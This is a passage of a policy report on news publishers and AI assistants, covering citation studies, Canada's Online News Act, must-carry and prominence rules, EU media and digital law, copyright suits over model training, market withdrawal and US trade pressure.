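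| Model | Covered the article's distinctive reporting | Linked to a Canadian news site | Named the outlet when the user had named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81% | 69% | 95% |
| Claude | 72% | 66% | 97% |
| Grok | 59% | 45% | 74% |
| ChatGPT | 54% | 29% | 86% |

When asked the general question, the models named the outlet that published the article in only 1–16% of answers. Owen and Bridgman conclude that naming sources by default is technically possible and that a rule requiring it may be the easiest reform to achieve. They are probably right, but the last column is weak evidence that models can do this, since a model can repeat a name the user has just typed. The links are better evidence, because a system that can link to a newspaper's website can presumably also print the newspaper's name.

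The coverage figures also need careful reading. Bridgman and Owen argue that these answers can replace a visit to the article, but most of the answers they counted gave only partial coverage. Of all answers to the general question, 7.9% were close paraphrases and 1.6% were word-for-word reproductions. Those two groups are the most likely to infringe under the test Szpunar proposed in the Hungarian case. The researchers also used language models to grade the answers. Claude was their main AI tool throughout the project, although it was one of the systems they tested. They say they reviewed all the content themselves.

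A day after the study came out, a reporter asked Miller whether the government was open to extending the Act to AI companies. Miller said the issue was making sure that companies acted responsibly, not opening up the legislation (Karadeglija, 2026, *Culture minister says ‘serious conversation’ needed about AI systems and news media*). He added that having news "cannibalized and regurgitated" undermined its purpose, and that the government needed a "serious conversation" about it, including with AI companies. This sounds sympathetic to publishers but doesn't commit the government to anything. According to howardalaw, the House of Commons heritage committee has since recommended that the government consider updating the Act to deal with AI. For now, publishers who want payment from a chatbot company have to rely on licences or on copyright, which several are using to sue OpenAI.

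### Refusing Google's AI

Canadian publishers, like British ones, complain that they can't keep their articles out of Google's AI without losing readers from Search. Paul Deegan, head of the trade association News Media Canada, told Cartt that the industry minister should ask Canada's Competition Bureau to study search and AI. Deegan also wants Google to split its crawler in two, one for search and one for AI, which the UK's CMA has refused to order. The industry department seems to have taken the complaint seriously. In notes for a meeting with the association in autumn 2025, it suggested asking what a fair opt-out from AI Overviews would look like, and how the government could stop platforms from retaliating against publishers that used it.

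Some publishers say the Online News Act has made matters worse. In October 2025, Parliament's heritage committee heard that the Act effectively forces publishers to surrender control over paywalled articles to Google's AI, according to The Wire Report's *Online News Act undermines outlets’ ability to prevent AI scraping, copyright violations*. Rudyard Griffiths, publisher of the news and commentary site The Hub, told the committee that outlets had to make all their content available to Google's AI to receive money from the Collective.

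The regulations don't say this. They require a news business to attest that Google makes its news available, and they don't mention AI. But Griffiths had a point in practice, because an outlet that blocked Googlebot would disappear from Search and could no longer truthfully make the attestation. The Act therefore gave publishers another reason not to block Google, besides the loss of readers. Blocking only Google-Extended would not have kept their news out of AI Overviews.

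The complaint has been weaker since June 2026, when Google said that the opt-out it was building for Britain would be available worldwide. A Canadian newspaper that uses the opt-out should be able to stay out of AI Overviews, remain in Search and keep its share of the money. But Google offers it voluntarily in Canada, where it has no duty like the British one to report on how well the opt-out works. Section 51 of the Act, which bars a platform from putting an eligible news business at an undue disadvantage, might protect publishers from retaliation. An exemption automatically lifts only the duty to bargain, but the CRTC can lift other provisions.

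Google did not respond to Cartt's request for comment on the Canadian complaints. It had publicly objected to the Act over links and unlimited liability, and the regulations largely settled both issues. Google opposed separate crawlers when the CMA considered them.

An opt-out would also protect paywalled articles less than Griffiths might hope. In the McGill study, models covered the distinctive reporting of 64% of paywalled articles and 70% of free ones. For the paywalled articles, they mostly found the same news on a free site. In some recorded cases, however, models cited paywalled pages directly and reproduced long passages. A publisher could fairly object to that under any of these laws, but the Online News Act gives publishers no way to find out that it has happened.

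The CRTC could address some of this when Google's exemption expires in October 2029. The Act allows it to renew the exemption with any conditions it considers appropriate, so it could require Google to offer a reliable opt-out from AI features or to report how often those features use Canadian articles. howardalaw expects Google to argue then that AI answers have overtaken the link-based search for which it agreed to pay.

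## Must-carry and prominence rules, and whether they reach AI assistants

The publishers who fought Google and Meta mostly wanted payment, or a way to keep their articles out of AI. Public broadcasters worry instead that the companies controlling what appears on screen will leave them out. Must-carry and prominence rules address that worry, but by early December 2026 no rule of either kind clearly obliged an AI assistant to show anyone's news. The Commission's WhatsApp order looks a little like such a rule, but it protects AI assistants rather than news. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest, since it will soon require OpenAI to consider how ChatGPT affects media pluralism.

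### From cable television to the home screen

By 1992 about 60% of American households with a television had cable, and in nearly every town only one company supplied it. That company competed with local broadcast stations for advertising. Congress feared that cable companies would drop the stations, which might then close and leave households that didn't have cable with nothing to watch. So it required cable systems with more than 12 channels to set aside up to a third of those channels for local commercial stations. Turner Broadcasting, which owned CNN, and other cable companies sued, arguing that the law violated their freedom of speech.

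In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the US Supreme Court agreed that a cable company speaks when it chooses its channels. But the must-carry law favoured local stations whatever they broadcast, so the majority asked only whether it served an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The Court gave great weight to the cable company's control of the wire into the home, which let it cut stations off from viewers. A newspaper can't block other newspapers in this way, and in 1974 the Court had struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. The Court also saw little risk that viewers would mistake a local station's programmes for the cable company's own views.

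Four justices thought Congress had favoured the stations for their content, but the majority sent the case back for evidence that the stations were in danger. In 1997 the Court upheld the law by five votes to four. By then the record showed that cable companies had met their obligations 87% of the time by using previously unused channels.

Internet-connected televisions have no shortage of channels, so governments began regulating what people see first. Since 2018 the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive has let member states ensure "appropriate prominence" for services of general interest, and the UK's Media Act 2024 requires major smart-television platforms to carry public broadcasters' apps and display them prominently. In July 2025 the UK regulator Ofcom called for public service programmes to be easy to find on YouTube too. These measures all concern whole items, such as a channel,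 an app or a programme in a list.

### A day's warning for recognised media

Article 18 of the European Union's Media Freedom Act of 2024 gives recognised media some protection when a very large platform moderates their content. It is weaker than a must-carry rule, although people often discuss it as one.

To qualify, a media outlet must declare to the platform that it discloses its owners, is editorially independent of governments and political parties, and answers to a regulator or a widely accepted press council. It must also declare that it doesn't publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. If the platform rejects the declaration, the outlet can go to mediation.

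Suppose Facebook accepts a regional newspaper's declaration and later decides that one of the newspaper's posts breaches Facebook's terms. Before removing the post or making it less visible, Facebook must give the newspaper its reasons and 24 hours to reply, or less in a crisis. It can then remove the post anyway. If Facebook repeatedly restricts the newspaper's posts without good grounds, the newspaper can demand talks and ask the European Board for Media Services, a body of national regulators, for an opinion. Facebook must also publish yearly figures on such restrictions. None of this applies when Facebook is removing illegal content, protecting minors, or reducing the systemic risks that the Digital Services Act requires it to address.

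The article covers only providers of a "very large online platform", which the European Commission designates under the Digital Services Act from among platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, Reddit and Roblox became very large online platforms, but ChatGPT was instead designated a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and counted it as a search engine because searching the web is one of the ways it can answer prompts.

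ChatGPT appears to fall outside Article 18, as does Google Search with its AI Overviews, because the Media Freedom Act's definition mentions only platforms. However, *Article 18 ‘Media privilege’*, from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes the article as covering "platforms or search engines". The Act's wording is against this reading, and so is the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026), which describes the companies covered as "storing and disseminating to the public" information that includes journalism. That description fits Facebook and YouTube much better than a chatbot. The guidelines are not binding, though, and only the Court of Justice can settle the point.

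Even on the Irish reading, the article would have little effect on AI answers. It applies when a company restricts an outlet's content for breaching the company's terms. When an assistant answers from three newspapers and ignores a fourth, the company isn't claiming that the fourth breached its terms. The duty could matter only if OpenAI adopted a policy of excluding a particular outlet.

### Canada's duty to make programmes discoverable

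Canada's Online Streaming Act, which became law in April 2023, extended the Broadcasting Act to "online undertakings", services such as Netflix and Spotify that transmit programmes to the public over the internet. The regulator, the CRTC, can make these services pay towards Canadian content and can set conditions on how they present programmes, including the "discoverability" of Canadian ones. In June 2024 it ordered streaming services with at least C$25 million in annual Canadian revenue, and no affiliation with a Canadian broadcaster, to contribute 5% of that revenue to funds that include support for local news. Several large American services challenged the order in court, and the Canadian government has made concessions on digital policy under US trade pressure.

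ChatGPT and Claude are very probably outside the Broadcasting Act. The Act defines a programme as sounds or images intended to inform, enlighten or entertain, but excludes images that consist mainly of text, so a written answer about the news is not a programme. A spoken answer or a generated video comes closer, but the CRTC would have to decide that a reply composed for one person is a transmission to the public, which seems a strained interpretation.

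The Act could affect AI assistants indirectly. If a streaming service used an assistant to suggest what to watch, the service would still be responsible for making Canadian programmes discoverable and might have to adjust the assistant's suggestions. The Act bars the CRTC from requiring a specific algorithm or source code, so the CRTC would have to state the result it wanted and let the company choose the method.

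### What ChatGPT's designation adds

By January 2027, OpenAI must comply with the Digital Services Act's extra duties for very large search engines, which include assessing and reducing the systemic risks of its service and submitting to independent audits. The lawyers Vermeulen and Lemoine argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that, because the Act lists media pluralism among these risks, OpenAI should assess how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects the visibility of publishers.

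This seems right, at least for answers that use web search, the function the designation is based on. ChatGPT's search had 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine are less certain that the duties cover answers given without a search, though they see a case for treating the rest of the chat service as a "related system". This uncertainty may not matter much for recent news, since the model usually has to search for it.

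The duty is much weaker than a must-carry rule because OpenAI chooses its own remedies. The Commission can find them inadequate and impose a fine, but the Act does not require ChatGPT to show any particular outlet. The Act may be most useful for gathering evidence, since approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the same power to examine whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

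### What the broadcasters want, and their evidence

In July 2026 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters with 113 members, asked a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva to recognise public service media as a "trust anchor" in national AI rules, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) makes more specific requests, calling for citations in an agreed format with prominent links, regular accuracy figures for each language and market, and attention from regulators to the "prominence and findability" of public service content. The EBU's members are also pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on digital services and media pluralism, according to EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news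 content* (2025).

These requests are in some tension. According to InPublishing, the first principle of the industry campaign that grew out of this work is "No consent – no content", meaning that AI tools may use news only with permission. Broadcasters would like to be able to withhold their work and also to have it shown prominently when they don't. The American law that created must-carry gives local commercial stations a similar choice every three years. Each can insist on carriage, or negotiate with cable companies and withhold its signal if they can't agree. A station that insists on carriage can't charge for it, so broadcasters who wanted both payment and guaranteed prominence would be asking for more than American stations get.

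In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", came from real searches. The broadcasters' journalists then graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions to the broadcaster's reporting.

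"News Integrity in AI Assistants" found a significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30–37% for the other assistants, mostly because its claims about sources were wrong or impossible to check. Of the answers that cited the participating broadcaster, 15% contained significant inaccuracies that misrepresented its content.

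This is good evidence that assistants were unreliable on news in mid-2025. The questions weren't designed to trip them up, and the researchers chose topics that the broadcasters had covered. But the graders worked for organisations with a stake in the result, and the study didn't compare the assistants' answers with those people find through ordinary search. The models have also changed a lot since. The share of answers in which the BBC found significant problems had already fallen from 51% in its earlier round to 37%. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from the AI benchmark run by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, still finds that chatbots have "a confidence problem".

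The test supports prominence rules less strongly than accuracy rules. Every question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, so the test was a crude trial of prominence, and the results were not encouraging. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical segment from the station as fact and linked to a video from The Telegraph instead. The study had no comparison group of answers without the instruction, so it cannot show whether the instruction improved the answers or made them worse. It suggests that a company told to credit a broadcaster could comply by attributing to it things it never reported.

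A case for prominence rules needs evidence about which outlets AI assistants leave out. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* (2026) gathers such evidence by testing which sources ten AI systems make visible in Hungary. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found chatbots using outlets that the EU has banned. This shows that the choice of sources matters, but an assistant could fix this problem by excluding a few sites, without promoting any outlet.

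### What it would mean to carry a source in one answer

Suppose a public broadcaster reported in February that the local hospital's maternity ward will close on 1 March. Yesterday the regional newspaper reported that the health authority has postponed the closure until June. A resident asks a chatbot when the ward will close, and a new law requires assistants to carry the public broadcaster.

The chatbot could fetch the broadcaster's page, give it to the model with the newspaper's, and let the model leave the older date out of the answer. It would arguably have carried the broadcaster, but the resident would never know. If the law instead required the answer to use the broadcaster's reporting, the chatbot would have to mention 1 March, which would make a correct answer confusing. A cable company with an empty channel could add a station without changing the others, but every source that goes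 into an answer changes what it tells the reader.

A link below the answer would not change the text, but readers normally assume a link supports the claim above it, and this one would contradict that claim.

The rule closest to cable must-carry would require a separate box beside the answer, with the broadcaster's name, its headline, the date and a few of its own words. The broadcaster's work would stay whole, and nobody would mistake it for the assistant's view. In a spoken answer, though, the box would become an announcement the user hadn't asked for. The regulator would also have to decide which outlets qualify and which questions call for a box, since many questions about a hospital have nothing to do with news. A government that picked the outlets might favor its allies. Article 18's declaration system is one way to reduce that risk, because it relies on published criteria and independent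 oversight.

### The free-speech objection

An American law of this kind would probably fail in court. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or demote users' posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined the laws' full range of applications. But the majority said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, and that a state may not interfere to advance "its own vision of ideological balance".

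The objection is stronger for a chatbot than for a news feed, because a chatbot answers in its own words instead of presenting other people's posts, and readers will attribute the answer to it. The facts that led the court to uphold the cable law are also missing. A person who dislikes what ChatGPT leaves out can open another app, and a law that favoured "trusted" news would be much harder to describe as content-neutral than one that favoured every local station.

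One reply is that a model's output may not be the company's speech. In her separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Barrett asked whether the First Amendment protects a platform's choices in the same way if its owners leave them to an AI tool. The Court left that question open. But developers write instructions and train their models to prefer some kinds of answer, so it would be surprising if their choices of sources had no protection.

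A duty to cite is lighter than a duty to carry because it only requires an assistant to name the sources it used, without restricting which sources it chooses or what it says. American courts are also more lenient toward rules that make companies disclose plain facts about their products, unless the rules are unduly burdensome. The McGill study of Canadian news suggests that a duty to cite is feasible. Google argued to the CMA that a strict version would fill answers with dozens of irrelevant links, which is a reason to limit the duty to sources the answer relies on.

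Citation gives publishers less than they might hope. Reeves (2026) notes in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Citation also doesn't help outlets the assistant never uses, and must-carry was meant to help outlets that would otherwise be left out. A chatbot that answered every question about the hospital from the regional newspaper, and always cited it, would fully comply with a citation requirement without ever including the public broadcaster.

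European governments have more legal freedom to require prominence. In 2007 the EU Court of Justice accepted that Belgium could make cable companies in Brussels carry certain channels to protect pluralism, if it chose the channels by objective criteria that broadcasters could know in advance. A similar rule for AI assistants would have to define what counts as carrying a source, and no government has yet done so.

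## Territorial reach, withdrawal from markets and trade pressure

A law that covers an AI developer on paper may still have little effect on it. The developer may have trained its model in a country where the law has no force, or it may stop offering the product that the law covers. And because nearly all the companies in these cases are American, the US government can press other countries to drop their laws.

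### Suing at home over training abroad

In November 2024 a group of Canadian news companies, including the Globe and Mail, CBC/Radio-Canada and the publisher of the Toronto Star, sued OpenAI in Ontario, alleging that it scraped their websites to train its models. According to Stephens in *No Surprise*, their claims include copyright infringement, breach of contract, unjust enrichment and getting around technical protections. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case or leave it to the American courts. On 7 November 2025 Justice Jessica Kimmel largely refused. She dropped four OpenAI companies from the case and kept six.

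Sookman (2025), a Canadian copyright lawyer, explains that Kimmel decided only whether an Ontario court could hear a case against these companies, not whether Canadian copyright law covers what they did. To establish jurisdiction, the publishers needed only to show a connection between the dispute and Ontario, and the threshold at this stage is low.

Kimmel found three connections to Ontario. OpenAI did business there, since it crawled websites, advertised and sold services to people in the province, though she pointed to no office or servers. The publishers had an arguable case that some of the copying infringed their rights in Ontario. They also had an arguable case that OpenAI was bound by their websites' terms of use and had broken them by scraping the sites for commercial purposes.

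OpenAI also argued that a Canadian court would cause problems if it found training unlawful after American courts had found it lawful. Kimmel answered that two countries may have different laws and that this is no reason to block a claim in one of them, according to the local news site Barrie 360. The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026 (The Canadian Press, *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead*, 2026). By then publishers had also sued Anthropic in Ontario (The Canadian Press, *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario*, 2026).

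Canadian publishers can bring an American developer before their own courts, but it is much less clear that they can win there on claims about training. On 24 November 2026, eleven days after the OpenAI appeal, Canada's Federal Court struck out a proposed class action by four authors against Meta over its Llama models. Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026), a news item from a company that sells writing software, reports that the court did so because Meta had done the copying and training in the United States. Similar suits against Meta continue in British Columbia and Quebec. The Federal Court's decision doesn't bind the Ontario court, but it addresses the question that Kimmel left for later, and OpenAI will certainly cite it.

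Sookman's criticism of the Ontario ruling suggests why the publishers may struggle. Kimmel relied on a Supreme Court of Canada decision about transmitting works over the internet, under which Canadian law can apply if a transmission starts or ends in Canada. Later Federal Court decisions did not extend this to copying, for which they considered only where the copy was made. On that view, OpenAI could scrape every newspaper in Canada onto American servers without making a copy in Canada.

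The publishers could instead concentrate on ChatGPT's answers to people in Canada, for which territory is less of an obstacle than it is for training. They could also rely on their terms of use, because a contract can forbid scraping wherever the crawler is. Sookman doubts that the terms bind OpenAI, since Kimmel did not examine whether the company knew about them or how a crawler could accept them. A publisher would find it easier to show that OpenAI knew about its conditions if it put them in robots.txt rather than behind a link at the bottom of the page.

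### Getty Images and the imported model

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, faced the same problem when it sued Stability AI in the UK over Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. Stability AI is a London company, but that did not help Getty, because the training claim depended on where the copying happened. By the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and abandoned its claims about training and the model's outputs, according to *United Kingdom*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

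Getty's remaining copyright argument relied on a British law against importing or dealing in an "infringing copy", which includes an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The rule exists for things like pirated DVDs, but Getty argued that it also covered Stable Diffusion. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) explains that Getty was asking the court to imagine that Stability had made the model in the UK, and then to treat its distribution there as unlawful.

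The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected Getty's argument on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an "article" can be intangible, as Wilkins (2025) notes in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, so software isn't exempt simply because it isn't imported in physical form. But she found that the model is not an infringing copy because it does not store or reproduce Getty's photographs.

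Getty has permission to appeal. It argues that the model can be an infringing copy even if it never contained a copy. The judge who granted permission said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025, Press Gazette). That seems right, because if Getty wins, a developer could no longer avoid British copyright law by training a model in another country and then distributing it in Britain. But a company that kept its model on American servers and let British people use it over the internet could still argue that it had imported nothing.

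The judge's finding also depends on the model. A week after her ruling, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of German song lyrics, because they could reproduce the lyrics almost word for word. A developer whose model has memorised news articles therefore has a weaker legal position in Europe than Stability had in London, wherever the training took place.

### Making copyright a condition of sale

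The EU's AI Act sets conditions for anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, much as a car sold in Europe must have brakes that meet European standards even if it was built in Japan. The Act does not declare that training a model in Oregon infringes European copyright.

Article 53(1)(c) requires the provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs from the text and data mining exception. Article 53(1)(d) requires it to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. According to Recital 106, part of the Act's introductory text, the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place, so that no company gains an advantage in Europe by following lower standards elsewhere.

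The AI Act's clearest statement about foreign training is in a recital, which weakens it. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't create a duty by itself. A developer could argue that EU copyright law doesn't apply to copies made in Oregon, so a policy that ignores European opt-outs there still complies with that law. The best reply is that Article 53 itself mentions the opt-outs, and Article 2 applies the Act to providers based outside the EU. Since most leading developers train outside Europe, the duty would achieve very little if it covered only training in Europe. The Hungarian case may not settle the question, since Szpunar advised the Court to leave training aside.

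The Act also gives publishers less than a copyright claim would. The European Commission enforces these duties, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It checks whether the provider has a policy and a summary, but doesn't examine the training data work by work. Publishers can complain to the Commission, but the Act gives them no damages. Under the Commission's template for the summary, large developers need only list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content, so a regional newspaper could easily be in the training data but not on the list.

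When a law is tied to local users or local revenue, regulators do not have to establish where a company's conduct took place or where it keeps its servers. Australia charges platforms on their Australian advertising revenue, Canada counts monthly users in Canada, and the CMA's publisher rule covers AI answers that Google shows to people in the UK. The drawback is that such laws mostly concern what a service shows or earns. The AI Act is also tied to the local market, but it is unusual in trying to govern how a company trained its model.

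### When leaving is a credible threat

If a law applies to a company only because it has local users, the company can avoid the law by no longer serving them. Governments should take a threat to withdraw seriously when leaving would cost the company less than complying. Complying can also raise its costs elsewhere, since a platform that pays publishers in one country can expect similar demands in others.

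Google News in Spain is the clearest case. In autumn 2014 Spain amended its copyright law so that news aggregators would owe publishers "equitable compensation" for showing even short extracts of their articles. Publishers could not waive the payment, even if they ran small websites that wanted to appear in Google News. This prevented Google from asking publishers for free permission, as it had in Germany the year before and would later do in France.

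Google closed Google News in Spain on 16 December 2014, two weeks before the law took effect, and removed Spanish publishers from its news service in other countries. Google said it could not afford to pay because the service carried no advertising and made no money. AEDE, the newspaper association that had campaigned for the law, had wanted Google to pay and apparently had not expected it to leave. After the closure, AEDE called on the Spanish government and competition authorities to intervene.

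Economists used the closure to study how aggregators affect newspapers. Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil found that daily visits to Spanish news sites fell by 8% to 14%, with bigger losses at outlets that had fewer visitors to begin with. Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jenő Pál found that former Google News users read about 20% less news overall and viewed about 10% fewer pages on publishers' own sites than similar people who hadn't used it. Large newspapers lost little because their readers went to them directly, while small ones lost readers who had found them through Google.

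Google kept its search engine running in Spain, and with it nearly all of its Spanish revenue. People who missed Google News could still search for news on Google. Closing Google News therefore did Google very little harm but hurt small publishers considerably, so Google could wait.

Google News stayed closed in Spain for seven and a half years. In November 2021 Spain put the EU press publishers' right into national law in a form that let publishers negotiate with Google individually. Google announced the next day that it would return, and it reopened the service on 22 June 2022. Spain had to implement the EU directive anyway, so the change can't be attributed entirely to Google's withdrawal. But Spain's compulsory payment never raised any money from Google News, because the service was closed.

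Meta followed the same logic when it removed news in Canada. It had said that links to news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, so it could drop them and keep its users and advertisers. Meta also ended existing deals, including a 2021 agreement to pay Torstar, the Toronto Star's owner, to use its articles for three years. According to the trade magazine Canadian Lawyer, Meta invoked a termination clause after the Online News Act came into force. The law was meant to help publishers get such deals, but it could leave those that already had one worse off.

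In January 2021 Google told an Australian Senate committee that it would have no real choice but to withdraw its search engine if the News Media Bargaining Code passed as drafted. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, replied that Australia did not respond to threats, and Microsoft said it would be happy to invest in Bing there. Google stayed and signed deals with publishers. Leaving would have meant giving up billions of dollars a year and giving a competitor a whole country in which to improve its product. It would also have shown other governments what happens when a country does without Google, which Google may not have wanted. In Canada two years later, Google threatened to remove only news links.

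### Which of the two a frontier model resembles

Developers have often kept AI products out of the EU, but usually only for months. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023 after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and restored it about four weeks later with changes to its privacy information and controls. Google left the EU out when it expanded Bard to 180 countries in May 2023, then launched it there in July. Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back Apple Intelligence features from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, and brought them to iPhones there the following April.

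Meta's restriction has lasted longer. The licence for its free downloadable model, Llama 4, gives no rights to people or companies based in the EU, although they can use products that others build with it. Meta earns little directly from the downloads, so it loses very little by withholding them, as with news links.

Most of these disputes concerned privacy or the Digital Markets Act, not payment for news. The closest case to a withdrawal over media law is the delayed French launch of Google's AI Overviews, which reached Germany, Italy, Spain and several other EU countries in March 2025 but France only in July 2026. Google's commitments to French publishers probably contributed to the delay, but Google launched the feature in France while those commitments were still in force and the dispute over payment was unresolved.

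A paid frontier model sold to consumers and businesses looks much more like search. The developer has already paid for training, so each additional country brings in revenue at the cost of serving its users. Competitors with models of similar quality are ready to take any customers it gives up. A company might leave a small market to avoid an expensive law, but leaving the EU, with about 450 million people, to avoid respecting opt-outs or publishing a summary would be very costly.

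Partial withdrawal is easier for AI developers than it was for search companies because AI developers are often short of computing power. A company that can't serve everyone who wants its newest model loses less by launching it somewhere else first. Delays in countries with demanding laws could therefore cost developers fairly little, particularly for a model released in stages.

A developer can also restrict what its product covers instead of withdrawing it. In 2024 Google made Gemini decline many questions about elections and refer people to Google Search. If a country extended its bargaining code to chatbots, developers would probably stop their assistants from linking to that country's newspapers rather than leave the market. This would harm a developer more than dropping news from Facebook harmed Meta, because people who ask an assistant about current events expect an answer and can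 get one from a competitor. But it would do far less harm than leaving, and publishers could again lose both the payment and the readers.

### Pressure from Washington

The US government has become much more active in defending its technology companies from foreign laws. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum calling for tariffs and other responses to digital taxes, fines and rules that the administration considered unfair to American companies. In August he threatened countries that kept such measures with further tariffs and limits on exports of American chips. The chip threat is especially relevant to AI, since a country that wants its own AI industry will probably need those chips.

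Canada was the first to give way. It had introduced a 3% tax on large companies' revenue from digital services, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax, and two days later Canada announced it would repeal the tax so the talks could resume.

The EU resisted US pressure more. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over advertising technology in September 2025, Trump threatened a trade investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the US to impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. In December the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named possible targets, including Spotify, SAP and the AI developer Mistral. Later that month the State Department barred the former commissioner Thierry Breton, who had promoted the Digital Services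 Act, from entering the United States.

The Commission replied that its rules apply to every company operating in the EU, whatever its nationality, and that Europe has a sovereign right to regulate its own market. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had told the European Parliament in September that "Europe will always decide for itself". The Commission's record since then mostly supports that claim. In the summer of 2026 it ordered Meta to open WhatsApp to rival assistants, told Google to open Android and fined Google €890 million. Outsiders can't tell how many cases it delayed opening, or how many fines it reduced, because of the threats.

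### Does Australia's charge discriminate?

The National Foreign Trade Council, an American business association whose members include Meta, called Australia's proposed News Bargaining Incentive a "discriminatory retroactive digital services tax" aimed at a narrow group of mostly American companies. It also considered the charge inconsistent with the free trade agreement between Australia and the United States (Sinha, 2026, *Include OpenAI in Australia's news bargaining incentive, local publishers say*).

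All the companies targeted by the April 2026 draft were American or, in TikTok's case, had majority American-backed ownership. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was unconcerned about a US reaction, saying "We're a sovereign nation" (Associated Press, *Australia moves to tax Meta, Google and TikTok to fund newsrooms*, 2026). He also argued that a large multinational should not be able to profit from journalists' work without compensating them. Parliament passed the law four months later.

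The Act sets thresholds for users and advertising revenue and doesn't mention nationality, which weakens the claim that it discriminates against American companies. It applies to them because they run the largest search engines and social networks in Australia. Google also weakened the claim by objecting that the plan arbitrarily left out Microsoft, Snapchat and OpenAI, which are American too. A trade lawyer could still argue that Australia chose the thresholds knowing which companies they would cover. But that is true of most rules for very large platforms, and if it were enough to show discrimination, most of those rules would be discriminatory.

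The complaint about retroactivity is stronger, because the first period for Google and Meta to make deals seems to have ended before the law passed. Australia could have avoided this by starting the scheme a year later.

### Ottawa tells its regulator to back down

Canada's Online Streaming Act shows how trade pressure can undo a media law without a repeal. The CRTC had decided to triple the 5% contribution it required from streaming services. In June 2026 the culture minister, Marc Miller, said the government was directing the CRTC to back down and would itself give the sector C$600 million, according to The Globe and Mail's *Ottawa directing CRTC to change course on online streaming act* (2026). The United States had identified the Act as a trade irritant.

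The Canadian producers who were supposed to benefit may not lose much while the subsidy lasts. But the money will now come from taxpayers instead of Netflix and the other streaming companies, and a future government can cut a subsidy more easily than it can rewrite a regulator's rules. The Online News Act faces the same pressure, because American negotiators have listed it alongside the streaming law and Canada's talks with Meta about news became linked to the trade negotiations.

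Canada's position differs from Australia's partly because Canada sends about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States, while Australia sends only a small share. The kind of law also matters. Washington can press ministers to repeal a tax or direct a regulator, but ministers can't tell an Ontario judge how to decide the publishers' case against OpenAI. Parliament could end such a suit by changing copyright law, but that would be slower and much more visible than a direction to the CRTC. Private rights are therefore harder to trade away, even though territorial limits make them weaker against AI training.

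The table shows what ties each law to the country that made it and the most practical way for a company to avoid that law.

| Law | What ties it to the country | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright, as applied to training (Canada, UK) | Copying that takes place there | Train abroad, subject to the pending cases |
| Press publishers' right (EU) | Online use there of EU publishers' articles | Use only facts, links and very short extracts, or buy a licence |
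| Italy's bargaining rules | Use of press articles in Italy | Stop using the articles |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Placing a model on the EU market | Keep the model out of the EU |
| Article 102 (EU) | Effects on competition in the EU | Offer commitments, or show that it isn't dominant |
| Digital Markets Act (EU) | Designation based mainly on EU users and turnover | Keep a new feature out of the EU |
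| Digital Services Act (EU) | 45 million monthly users in the EU, for the strictest duties | Stay below the threshold |
| CMA's publisher rule (UK) | AI answers that Google shows to people in the UK, and Google's designation | Drop AI answers from search in the UK |
| News Media Bargaining Code (Australia) | A designated service that makes news available there | Sign enough deals, or remove news |
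| News Bargaining Incentive (Australia) | Users and advertising revenue in Australia | Sign at least eight deals; removing news does not help |
| Online News Act (Canada) | 20 million monthly users in Canada, and news available to them | Remove news, or pay for an exemption |
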